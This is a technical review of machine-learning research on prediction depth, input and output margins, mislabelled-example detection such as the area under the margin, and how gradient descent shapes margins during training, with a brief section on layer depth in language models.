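Baldock and colleagues trained 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. For each test image, they averaged the prediction depth, output margin and input margin over the 25 networks. Images with lower depths tended to have larger margins of both kinds. Depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin, so it accounts for about half of the variation in each (0.70² is 0.49). They repeated the comparison for all four datasets and all three architectures, on both training and test images, and describe the results as consistent.

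They conclude that the learned function is "locally simpler" near images with low prediction depths. If the measured input margins are accurate, this is reasonable in the sense that the prediction stays the same over a larger distance around these images. But they used the one-step estimate, which is least reliable for images far from the decision boundary.

The one-step estimate also means that the two correlations are not independent evidence, because its numerator is the output margin whenever the runner-up class has the nearest linearised boundary. For a single network and such an image,

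log(estimated input margin) = log(output margin) − log(gradient norm).

The two correlations would therefore be almost identical if the gradient norm varied only a little and its variation were unrelated to depth. For example, suppose the log gradient norm has a fifth of the standard deviation of the log output margin, and is uncorrelated with both the log output margin and depth. If the correlation with depth were −0.70 for the output margin, it would then be −0.70/√(1 + 0.2²), or about −0.69, for the estimated input margin.

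The published figures are therefore what we would expect even if the gradient norm carried no information about depth. They don't prove that it carries none, since other combinations of variances and correlations could also give −0.69. Baldock and colleagues don't report the correlation between depth and the gradient norm itself, or input margins measured with an iterative attack, either of which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

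There is some independent evidence that input margins are larger for easy images. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, measured the distance to the decision boundary mainly with a minimum-norm attack, so the output margin was not part of the formula. They compared this distance with four other signs that an image is typical of its dataset:

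- Networks of different sizes agree about it.
- Those networks are confident about it.
- A network's output for it changes little after further training on other data.
- Networks still classify it correctly when their training includes noise to protect privacy.

All five measures correlated strongly with one another on four datasets. They also correlated with human judgement. When people chose the least representative of nine handwritten digits, 25% of their choices came from the 10% of images with the shortest distances.

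Prediction depth was not among the five measures, so these results support only a general link between input margins and easy images. The digit 1 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was a clear exception. Networks were extremely confident about it, but small changes to the image were enough to alter the prediction, so output confidence was a poor guide to the distance from the boundary for that class.

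### Reducing the output margin

Correlations across images can't show whether changing the margin would change the depth. Baldock and colleagues therefore tried to train networks with small output margins by changing the loss function and the method of descent.

The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as output margins grow. They replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss, which for an image with correct label i is

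loss = Σ max(0, zⱼ − zᵢ), summed over all classes j other than i.

(The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would penalise correct predictions.) This loss is zero as soon as the correct class has the highest logit, so minimising it does not require a larger margin. The second change replaced stochastic descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of images, with full-batch descent at a learning rate 625 times lower. Earlier work had linked the noise of small batches to larger margins.

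Full-batch descent needs a lot of computation, so they used a smaller problem: VGG16 had to tell horses from deer in 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, half of each. They trained with all four combinations of loss and descent:

| Loss | Descent | Mean accuracy | Mean output margin | Clustering only in the latest layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Stochastic | 87.6% | 16 | No |
| Cross-entropy | Full-batch | 86.7% | 11 | No |
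| Zero-margin hinge | Stochastic | 83.9% | 0.06 | No |
| Zero-margin hinge | Full-batch | 69.5% | 0.0002 | Yes |

Clustering here means that images of the same class have similar activations, so the probes classify them accurately. If clustering appears only in the last layers, many images have high prediction depths. In the main text, Baldock and colleagues compare the first and last conditions. The output margin differs by a factor of 80,000 and the clustering moves to the last layers, as they predicted.

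The two middle conditions, in the appendix, make the result harder to interpret. Changing only the loss cut the output margin more than 250-fold without moving clustering to the latest layers. Clustering moved there only when the margin fell by a further factor of 300, and accuracy also dropped by 14 percentage points in that step. The output margin might start to matter below some threshold, but four conditions are too few to show one.

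A simpler explanation is that the last network had learned very little. It reached 69.5% accuracy on a two-class problem, where guessing gives 50%. In most of its layers, the probes were only slightly more accurate than in an untrained network. The hinge loss provides no gradient for images already on the right side of the boundary, so training can end with the inner layers close to their random starting values. In that case, poor learning would cause both the small margin and the late clustering. The low learning rate can't fully explain the poor learning, since cross-entropy with full-batch descent had an even lower rate and reached 86.7%.

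The output margin itself also can't determine the prediction depth, because rescaling the last layer's weights changes the margin without changing the earlier layers. Multiplying those weights by 80,000 in the fourth network would raise its average output margin from 0.0002 to 16, matching the first network's. The activations in the earlier layers would stay the same, so their probes would return the same classes and the clustering would remain late. Dividing the first network's last-layer weights by the same factor would make its output margin tiny without delaying its clustering.

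The hinge loss makes this worse, because halving all the logits halves the loss. As long as some images are misclassified, training can lower the loss just by shrinking the logits. Part of the fall from 16 to 0.0002 may therefore come from smaller logits overall. A normalised output margin or an input margin would have helped show how much, but the published comparison of the four conditions gives only raw output margins.

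This objection applies less to the correlation of −0.70, because multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant shifts every log output margin by the same amount and leaves the correlation with depth unchanged. Comparing images within the same networks therefore gives better evidence than comparing differently trained networks.

Baldock and colleagues note that their intervention did not minimise the output margin directly and that "there are many unknowns that may contribute to this effect". They don't claim that lowering prediction depth is enough for good accuracy. They expect their results to hold for larger networks, larger datasets and other tasks, but leave this for others to test.

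### Other measures of difficulty

Researchers have proposed many scores for how difficult an example is, and most of them correlate with each other. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared ten such scores on the CIFAR-10 training images, using 40 training runs of a ResNet-20 for most of the scores. The combination of scores that captures the most variation between images accounted for about 85% of it and weighted every score almost equally. They interpret this combination as a common notion of difficulty.

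Neither prediction depth nor the input margin was among the ten scores. Kwok and colleagues excluded anything that required adversarial attacks. The ten were:

- the loss and the accuracy, each averaged over training
- the area under the margin, which is the correct class's probability minus the highest other probability, averaged over training
- the number of times the network forgets an example, and the time from which it classifies the example correctly for good
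- two measures of error or gradient size early in training
- the variance of the gradient with respect to the pixels
- two scores that Carlini and colleagues had computed, agreement between networks and stability under further training

The list does include a measure related to the output margin and one closely related to the iteration learned. Both belong to the common direction, so prediction depth probably does too, but the published analysis doesn't show this.

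A correlation of 0.7 looks less impressive given that even the lowest rank correlation among the ten scores was above 0.6, though some of the scores have quite different definitions. Kwok and colleagues argue that a correlation between two difficulty scores must be quite high to suggest any special connection, and they name the results of Baldock and colleagues as an example. Images that are typical of their class probably have early predictions, large margins and low losses all at once. The comparison is not exact, because Kwok and colleagues used only training images and Baldock and colleagues' main margin result is for test images.

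Individual scores were also noisy. When Kwok and colleagues averaged a score over two separate sets of five runs, the median image's rank differed between the sets by 3% to 10% of the dataset size. Baldock and colleagues averaged over 25 networks, which removes much of this noise. The correlation between depth and margin within a single network could be quite different from the correlation after averaging.

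One later experiment suggests that prediction depth and input margin can differ as measures of difficulty. *L-WISE* (2024) compares several measures as predictors of how often people misidentify animals in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one made robust to adversarial changes slightly improved the predictions based on input margin, but not those based on prediction depth. The experiment measured prediction depth with linear probes instead of nearest neighbours.

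### Language models

Since 2023, several groups have studied whether language models also reach their final predictions in earlier layers on easy examples. These studies don't compare depth with either margin, so they test only part of the 2021 result. The input margin is also harder to define for text. Carlini and colleagues noted that for some language tasks it is unclear what should count as an adversarial change.

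*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) defines the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. The logit lens reads an answer from an inner layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations. The tuned lens first applies a linear correction trained for that layer. In Pythia 12B, a language model with 143 saved training checkpoints, depth under the tuned lens correlated positively with the iteration learned on all 11 multiple-choice tasks. The rank correlations were between 0.16 and 0.66, lower than those for the image classifiers. With the logit lens, two of the 11 correlations were negative, so the result depends on the method used to read the inner layers.

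Evidence on whether easy predictions need fewer layers is mixed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Punctuation and function words such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. Word frequency may explain part of this, because early layers favour common words whatever the context. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, and the model later replaced about 80% of those predictions.

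*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how strongly each layer of Llama 3.1 models influences later computation. The average depth of that influence did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of reasoning steps in a question, although the paper used only 20 examples per level.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled task, with 100 stories at each level of difficulty. Each story states a chain of family relations, and the model has to name the relation between two people in a single word. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The pattern was clearest in models trained further on the task without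 any constraint to preserve their general language ability. This study tracks when the answer becomes readable, whereas Csordás and colleagues track the influence of layers on later computation.

The most recent result suggests that depth adds a little information to what the final output contains. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) calculated the average depth at which each word's probability changes in a model, and compared this with human reading times for 81,957 words. People read words whose probabilities changed later in the model more slowly than equally surprising words whose probabilities changed earlier. The analysis controlled for the word's final probability and the model's overall uncertainty, both of which are related to the output margin. Depth contributed about a third as much as the model's uncertainty to predicting reading times, and its contribution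 varied so much between the eight collections of texts that the average gain was not statistically significant.

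## Mislabelled and noisy training examples

Most images in the experiments on prediction depth had correct labels. Researchers can create another kind of hard example by deliberately giving an image the wrong label. If a network learns to call one photograph of a bird a dog while still recognising similar photographs as birds, its prediction has to change within a short distance. Label noise therefore tests whether small margins occur where the function has to be complicated.

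*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) counted "critical samples", which are images close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on random labels or random inputs had many more of them than networks trained on the real data. The paper interprets this as a sign of a more complex decision surface. Later work measured images' distances to the boundary, separately for clean and corrupted images.

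### The margins of corrupted images

In *The Missing Margin* (2023), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two kinds of corruption. Label corruption gives an image a randomly chosen wrong label. Input corruption keeps the label but replaces the image with random pixels that have the same mean and standard deviation as the original.

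The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units, and a fifth of their training images were corrupted. The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers, but only a tenth of their training images were corrupted, because fitting more wrong labels would have required much larger networks. Nearly all the networks fitted their whole training set, including the corrupted examples.

For each network, Theunissen and colleagues used constrained optimisation to measure the input margins of 10,000 training images. They counted only images for which the network predicted the assigned label. The margin of a bird labelled "dog" is therefore the size of the smallest change to the image that stops the network from classifying it as a dog.

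Average margins grew with network size for every kind of image, and so did validation accuracy. Within a network, both mislabelled images and noise images had smaller average margins than clean images. Training on mislabelled images also made the margins of clean images much smaller at every network size, but training on noise images barely changed them except in the smaller MNIST networks, where Theunissen and colleagues suspect that fitting the noise used up capacity.

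The CIFAR-10 networks of a given size differed only in their training data, so the wrong labels must have caused the smaller margins. On MNIST, the networks with wrong labels also trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100, which could have contributed to their smaller margins.

In the 2024 thesis, Mouton repeated the measurements with the one-step estimate and found nearly the same averages, so the pattern does not depend on the estimator. The groups of images mostly ranked in the same order by hidden margin. But on MNIST, the normalised hidden margins shrank as the networks grew, even though accuracy improved.

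### The nearest example of another class

Theunissen and colleagues explain the effect of wrong labels with an upper limit that they call the maximum margin. For a training image x with label c,

cap(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all training images x′ whose label is not c.

If x and x′ have different assigned labels and the network predicts both labels, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. If it first changes at distance t from x, the input margin of x is at most t and that of x′ is at most ‖x − x′‖ − t. The two margins therefore sum to at most ‖x − x′‖.

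For example, suppose five training examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11. The first three belong to class A and the other two to class B. The table shows how mislabelling the example at 1 as B changes the margins of a classifier that puts each boundary halfway between neighbouring examples with different labels.

| Position | Cap, correct labels | Margin, correct labels | Cap, one wrong label | Margin, one wrong label |
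|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

One wrong label reduces the input margins of two correctly labelled neighbours as much as its own. It also makes the function more complicated, because the classifier needs three boundaries instead of one. With correct labels, a network can have an output margin of 8 at every example while its logit difference falls from 8 to −8 between positions 2 and 10, an average slope of 2. With the wrong label, the same fall must happen between positions 0 and 1, so the slope must reach at least 16 unless the output margins are smaller.

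Label corruption drastically reduced the caps of many MNIST images, both clean and mislabelled. In one of the largest MNIST networks, the mislabelled and clean images with the smallest margins tended to be close to each other. Label corruption only slightly reduced the caps of most CIFAR-10 images, and the link between closeness and small margins was less clear.

Mouton then compared each image's cap with its measured margin in the largest networks trained with wrong labels. The cap accounted for 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. The margins were about a tenth of the caps, whereas a boundary halfway between two images would make the margin about half the cap. Mouton concludes that closeness to other classes is part of the explanation, but other properties of the images or networks must also matter. The weak link on CIFAR-10 may arise because straight-line distance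 between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two photographs look.

The cap can't explain the small margins of the noise images, because replacing an image with noise usually raised its cap or left it unchanged. Every MNIST noise image in the sample was at least 10 units from the nearest image of another class. In the example above, moving the point at 1 to −40 and keeping its label A would raise its cap to 50, and the existing boundary at 6 would already give it a margin of 46. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that once a network has fitted such a remote image, training does little to move the boundary farther away. They didn't test this directly, but the margins of the MNIST noise images did vary unusually little.

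Correctly labelled data often leave room for large margins. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if all classes are at least 2r apart, there is an accurate classifier whose prediction stays the same within distance r of every example. It also finds that the classes in four image datasets are separated by much more than the usual size of adversarial changes. When ordinary networks have small margins on such data, the training method or the architecture must be responsible, because the classes are far enough apart to allow larger margins.

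*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves that, for any data distribution, fitting label noise makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial changes. It also gives theoretical and experimental evidence that uniformly random wrong labels do more harm than typical real labelling mistakes. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how much ordinary labelling errors reduce margins.

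A network can also fit a wrong label smoothly within a small neighbourhood of the image, even though its prediction has to change farther out. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined how the loss changes as the input moves away from a training image. In the largest networks, the loss was nearly flat around mislabelled images as well as clean ones. This shows that the local fit can be smooth, even if some of the flatness comes from large logits.

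### Detecting wrong labels with the output margin

The variant of the output margin that subtracts the highest other logit from the label's logit can help to find wrong labels. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compute it after every epoch for each training image x, using the image's assigned label y, whether or not that label is right. If Mₜ is its value after epoch t, the area under the margin, or AUM, is the average over the T epochs of training:

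AUM(x, y) = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T)/T.

When an image of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it raises its "dog" logit, while training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" logit. The second effect is usually stronger until the network memorises the image. Suppose Mₜ over four epochs is −5, −4, −2 and 3 for this image, and −1, 1, 3 and 5 for a difficult but correctly labelled dog. The network has fitted both labels by the last epoch, but the average margin (AUM) is −2 for the bird and 2 for the dog.

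Averaging also makes the ranking more stable. AUM rankings of the CIFAR-10 training images had rank correlations above 98% between networks of different depths and architectures, compared with roughly 75% for margins from a single epoch. Pleiss and colleagues take this as evidence that AUM depends more on the dataset than on the particular network.

AUM measures the conflict between an image's label and what the network has learned from other images, so it can be low even when the network's output margin is large. If the network predicts "bird" for the mislabelled image with an output margin of 8, then Mₜ is −8 or lower. The function may still be quite simple near that image at that stage of training, since it gives the bird the same class as its neighbours.

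To decide which AUMs are low enough to flag, Pleiss and colleagues add deliberately mislabelled examples:

1. They add a fake class to the c real ones and move N/(c + 1) of the N training images into it. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, this is about 4,091 images.
2. They train the network until the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, before it has memorised most of the wrong labels, and compute every image's AUM.
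3. They take the 99th percentile of the AUMs in the fake class as the threshold, and flag every other image with an AUM at or below it.
4. They repeat the procedure with different images in the fake class, so that they can also check the images they moved the first time.

With 40% of labels replaced at random, removing the flagged images reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.5% to 38.7% on CIFAR-100. Training only on the correctly labelled images gave errors of 9.7% and 39.0%. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, removing 13% of the training set reduced error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the method removes ambiguous images as well as mislabelled ones. On ImageNet, where the method flagged only 2.7% of the images, error rose from 24.2% to 24.4%.

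The threshold fails when many errors follow the same pattern. Suppose 40% of birds are labelled "dog" and the network learns these proportions, giving each bird a 60% probability of "bird" and 40% of "dog". A mislabelled bird then has a margin of log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. A bird assigned to the fake class has a probability of only 1/11 for that label, so its margin is about −1.8. Mislabelled birds can therefore lie above the threshold, although they still rank below correctly labelled ones, whose margin is about 0.4. In Pleiss and colleagues' tests with this kind of noise on CIFAR-10, AUM reduced test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method reached 16.0%. When only 20% of labels were wrong, AUM had the lowest error, at 10.3%.

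### Later detectors

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested AUM's ranking without its threshold. Each method flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, and its score is the percentage of wrong labels it misses. The table compares AUM with the margin at the last epoch, the average loss over training, and a new variant that averages the probabilities over all epochs before computing the margin. In "paired" noise, each class is confused with only one other.

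| Dataset and wrong labels | Last-epoch margin | AUM | Margin of average probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.4 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% paired | 11.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% paired | 29.6 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% human errors | 15.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| Clothing1M, 38% real errors | 30.5 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
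| Food-101N, 19% real errors | 46.2 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 36.2 |

Averaging over training helped in every row, and the margin's advantage over the loss was largest for paired noise. The loss depends only on the probability of the assigned label. If that probability is 0.4, the loss is the same whether one other class has the remaining 0.6 or nine classes share it equally. The margin is −0.4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so it shows whether a single other class is a better match. Pickler and colleagues recommend the variant that averages probabilities as the most reliable across their 17 settings, though no method was best in all of them.

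In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace the margin with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the network is uncertain. They give the entropy a positive sign when the prediction matches the label and a negative sign when it doesn't, then sum it over training. They score detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled images found. On three medical datasets with random wrong labels, their method beat AUM by 1.6 to 7.8 points, and AUM usually came second. On chest X-rays with real errors, their method scored 83.6 and AUM scored 80.3.

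AUM did less well on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors. It scored 74.5, compared with 81.4 for the entropy method and 79.2 for SIMIFEAT. SIMIFEAT, a 2022 method, looks for wrong labels among an image's nearest neighbours in the features of an already trained network, and needs no training on the mislabelled dataset. Its result suggests that much of the evidence for a wrong label is how closely images from other classes surround the image. This closeness is a property of the data, and it can produce a small input margin in any network that fits the labels.

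## How the two margins change during training

A network's margins change from epoch to epoch during training, although the distances between images of different classes stay fixed. The output margin usually grows. Experiments on the input margin have given conflicting results, and in the best-known one it shrank for most of training.

### Input margins from epoch to epoch

Mickisch and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and used DeepFool after every epoch to estimate the input margins of 1,000 randomly chosen images. Before training, the images lay very close to the decision boundary. The average margin jumped during the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, while accuracy rose. The pattern was the same in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and the margins of training and test images barely differed. The published Fashion-MNIST curves cover 40 epochs,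 and the trend continued with longer training. On MNIST, where the error was soon close to zero, the fall was small but visible. Mickisch and colleagues report the same trend on CIFAR-10 but left those results for a later version of the paper.

They then repeated the experiment with adversarial training, replacing half the images in each batch with altered ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the margins began to fall later and fell much less. On MNIST, the margins rose slightly during training, and the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice that of the ordinary network. Since the architectures were the same, this counts against the idea that the ordinary networks lacked the capacity for larger margins. Overfitting doesn't explain the fall either, because the margins shrank while test error was still falling.

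Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it shrank further during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss penalises these errors and so pulls the boundary towards the images. Once the boundary passes an image, the network classifies it correctly but with a tiny margin, which lowers the average margin of correctly classified images. This explains only part of the decrease, because the other correctly classified images also ended up closer to the boundary.

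DeepFool gives upper bounds on the margin, so the true margins late in training were no larger than reported. The margins after the first epoch may also have been smaller than reported, so the true fall may have been less steep. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the result with stronger attacks.

### Why output margins keep growing

The theory of output margins seems to predict the opposite. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies a linear classifier with weights w and no constant term, trained on two classes it can separate perfectly. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, keeps falling as the weights grow, so training never reaches a minimum and every output margin increases without limit.

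The direction of the weights does settle down. Once an example's output margin m is large, its pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵐ. An example with a margin of 5 pulls about 148 times as hard as one with a margin of 10. After the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. In the end, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps

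w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the support vector machine's solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example an output margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so the direction of w converges to that of ŵ. For this classifier, the output margin divided by the length of w is the input margin. Gradient descent therefore ends up maximising the smallest input margin in the training set, although nothing in the loss mentions distance.

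The smallest margin approaches its best possible value very slowly. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold but the gap only halves.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order r if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its logits by cʳ, as happens in a ReLU network with r layers and no constant terms. If θ is the vector of all the weights and q is the smallest output margin in the training set, their normalised output margin is q/‖θ‖ʳ. It can fall briefly during training, so they follow a smoothed version. For two classes and N training examples with output margins mₙ, it is

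smoothed margin = log(1/loss)/‖θ‖ʳ, where loss = Σ e^(−mₙ).

The numerator always lies between q − log N and q, so the two versions converge as the weights grow. Lyu and Li prove that the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is below 1, which can happen only when the network classifies every training example correctly. The proof covers ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but for ordinary gradient descent it requires a smooth network. Similar results hold for cross-entropy.

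They also prove that the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², with every output margin at least 1.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Solving the problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised output margin. For linear classifiers, every KKT point is a solution, but for deep networks a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

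Later work covers more kinds of networks and training methods. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers many networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including some with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. The optimiser also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier analyses that reached different conclusions about Adam, a widely used optimiser. One found that Adam favours a large output margin relative to the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while others found this for the ℓ∞ norm. In a linear classifier, dividing the output margin by the ℓ∞ norm of the weights gives the input margin in ℓ1, so the two conclusions concern different distances.

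### Do longer training runs help?

None of these theorems directly contradicts the results of Mickisch and colleagues. They apply only after the network has fitted every training example and concern the smallest output margin, whereas the experiment tracked average input margins from the first epoch.

Lyu and Li measured robustness late in training and found that it improved. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a learning rate that rose as the loss fell. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the loss fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸² and the normalised output margin grew 21-fold. They then used a minimum-norm attack to find what share of images the network still classified correctly after an ℓ2 change of a given size. This share rose on both training and test images, although for small changes the test results were almost the same throughout. Most of the improvement came before epoch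 935.

Both findings could be right if input margins fall while a network is fitting its data and recover much later. Lyu and Li first measured them after the period in which Mickisch and colleagues saw the steepest fall. But in the MNIST networks of Mickisch and colleagues, input margins kept shrinking after the error was almost zero, so the architecture, the attack or the unusual learning rate may also matter.

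Lyu and Li point out that robustness did not grow as fast as the normalised output margin. By the Lipschitz bound, the input margin is at least the normalised output margin divided by β, the Lipschitz constant of the network after dividing the weights θ by their length. β is always 1 in a linear classifier but can change during training in a deep network, so a larger normalised output margin does not necessarily mean a larger input margin.

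### Large output margins with small input margins

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show how far the two can diverge. In one of their examples, there are d training examples in d dimensions, where example j has the value √d in coordinate j and zero elsewhere. Half the examples belong to each class. Two networks each have one ReLU unit per example. The units for one class add to the output, those for the other class subtract from it, and the sign of the output gives the prediction. For d = 10,000, the networks compare as follows:

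| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit for example xⱼ | ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1) | ReLU(xⱼ·x/d) |
| Output margin at every example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Shortest distance to a zero output along one coordinate | 50 | 100 |
| Input margin | At least 50 | 1.41 |

B reaches the same output margin with smaller weights, so its normalised output margin is about twice as large. Its input margin, however, is at least 35 times smaller.

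In A, only one unit is active at each example, and the others stay off until the input has moved by 50. In B, the other units are exactly at the point of switching on. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite class switches on 5,000 units, each of which changes the output by 0.0004. Together they move the output from 1 to −1, although the input moves by only 2.83, and half of that movement is enough to reach the boundary.

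The general theorems use n training examples of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between any two different examples, which is small when all the examples are nearly orthogonal to each other.

- **Robust networks exist.** If p ≤ a·d for some constant a below 1, a two-layer ReLU network with n units can classify every example with an output margin of at least 1 and an input margin above (1 − a)√d/4.
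- **Training finds other networks.** Suppose n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and each class contains at least a share s of the examples. Then at every KKT point, whatever the network's width, a change with a length of order √(d/(s²n)) is enough to alter the prediction for any training example.

With balanced classes, input margins of order √d are therefore possible, but the margins after training are at most of order √(d/n). For nearly orthogonal data with n proportional to d, this upper limit stays constant as d grows. For random points, the theorem allows n to be about √d/log d, which makes the limit about d^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

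The mechanism is the same as in network B. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. Moving an input against all the examples of its own class and towards those of the other therefore lowers the activations that support the prediction and raises those that oppose it. A step of size proportional to 1/n along each example is enough to change the prediction, because the n effects on the output add up. The steps are nearly at right angles, so the length of the combined step grows more slowly than its effect and is about √n · √d/n = √(d/n). The same direction works for every training example, with its sign reversed for the other class.

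Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions. Moving the inputs by much less than √d along a single direction was enough to change the predictions for all the examples with nearly the smallest output margin. In the larger datasets, at least 92% of the examples were in this group. The result held even for n = d^1.5, far more examples than the theorem allows. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

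The theorem covers only training examples, and its limit on n excludes most real datasets. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a version for test examples and large training sets. Their data form k clusters with centres of length √d and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at most 1, in every coordinate. All the examples in a cluster have the same label, and the centres must satisfy

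k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, and its maximum size grows faster than any power of d.

Under these conditions, every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network classifies new examples accurately, but when the classes are balanced, a change of order √(d/k) alters the prediction for almost all of them. A network with one unit per cluster would require a change of more than √d/8 to alter its predictions. When the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would also give input margins of order √d. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network to a linear classifier whose weights combine all k cluster centres, so that the classifier is sensitive to movement along every centre at once.

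The condition on the centres is very strict in ordinary dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, it fails for any number of clusters if σ = 1. If σ = 1/√d, it allows at most nine clusters, even when the centres are exactly orthogonal. The result is therefore best read as a statement about how margins scale in very high dimensions, not as a prediction for a particular image classifier. Both papers describe the end of training, so they explain why input margins can be small but not why they shrink from one epoch to the next.

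On other data, maximising the normalised output margin does lead to the best input margin. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives both examples an input margin of 1. They prove that gradient descent reaches this boundary in the limit, but for almost all starting weights the distance from it shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 from 0 after 1,000 steps, it will be about 0.05 away after a million steps and 0.025 after a trillion. Convergence was often slower in their experiments.

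Smorodinsky and colleagues also discuss Min and Vidal's proof that gradient flow can find robust networks on clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU. The small input margins in the theorems of Vardi and Frei therefore depend on the type of unit as well as on the loss.

### Distances in different directions

The distance to the boundary can grow in some directions while it shrinks in others. *Neural Expansion* tracks these distances during training. For an input x with predicted class i and a direction v of length 1, the generalisation interval is

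GI(x, v) = the largest distance a such that the prediction stays i all the way from x to x + av.

The input margin is the smallest generalisation interval over all directions. The paper measures intervals along singular directions, which are orthogonal input directions ordered by how strongly a small movement along them changes the last inner layer. A direction's singular value is the strength of this effect.

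The main experiment used a fully connected MNIST network and 50 correctly classified images. After one epoch, the intervals averaged about 7 and were similar in all directions. After 50 epochs, the average was 11.5, and the intervals had grown in the less sensitive directions but shrunk in the most sensitive ones. The search stopped at a distance of 20, so the averages understate any longer intervals. The averages also include many directions with no first-order effect, since the input had 784 directions but the last inner layer had only 512 units.

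A linear function with ten input directions shows how the average can rise while the minimum falls:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 2 | 4 |
| Slope in the sensitive direction | 1 | 4 |
| Slope in each of the other nine | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interval in the sensitive direction | 2 | 1 |
| Interval in each of the other nine | 10 | 20 |
| Average interval | 9.2 | 18.1 |
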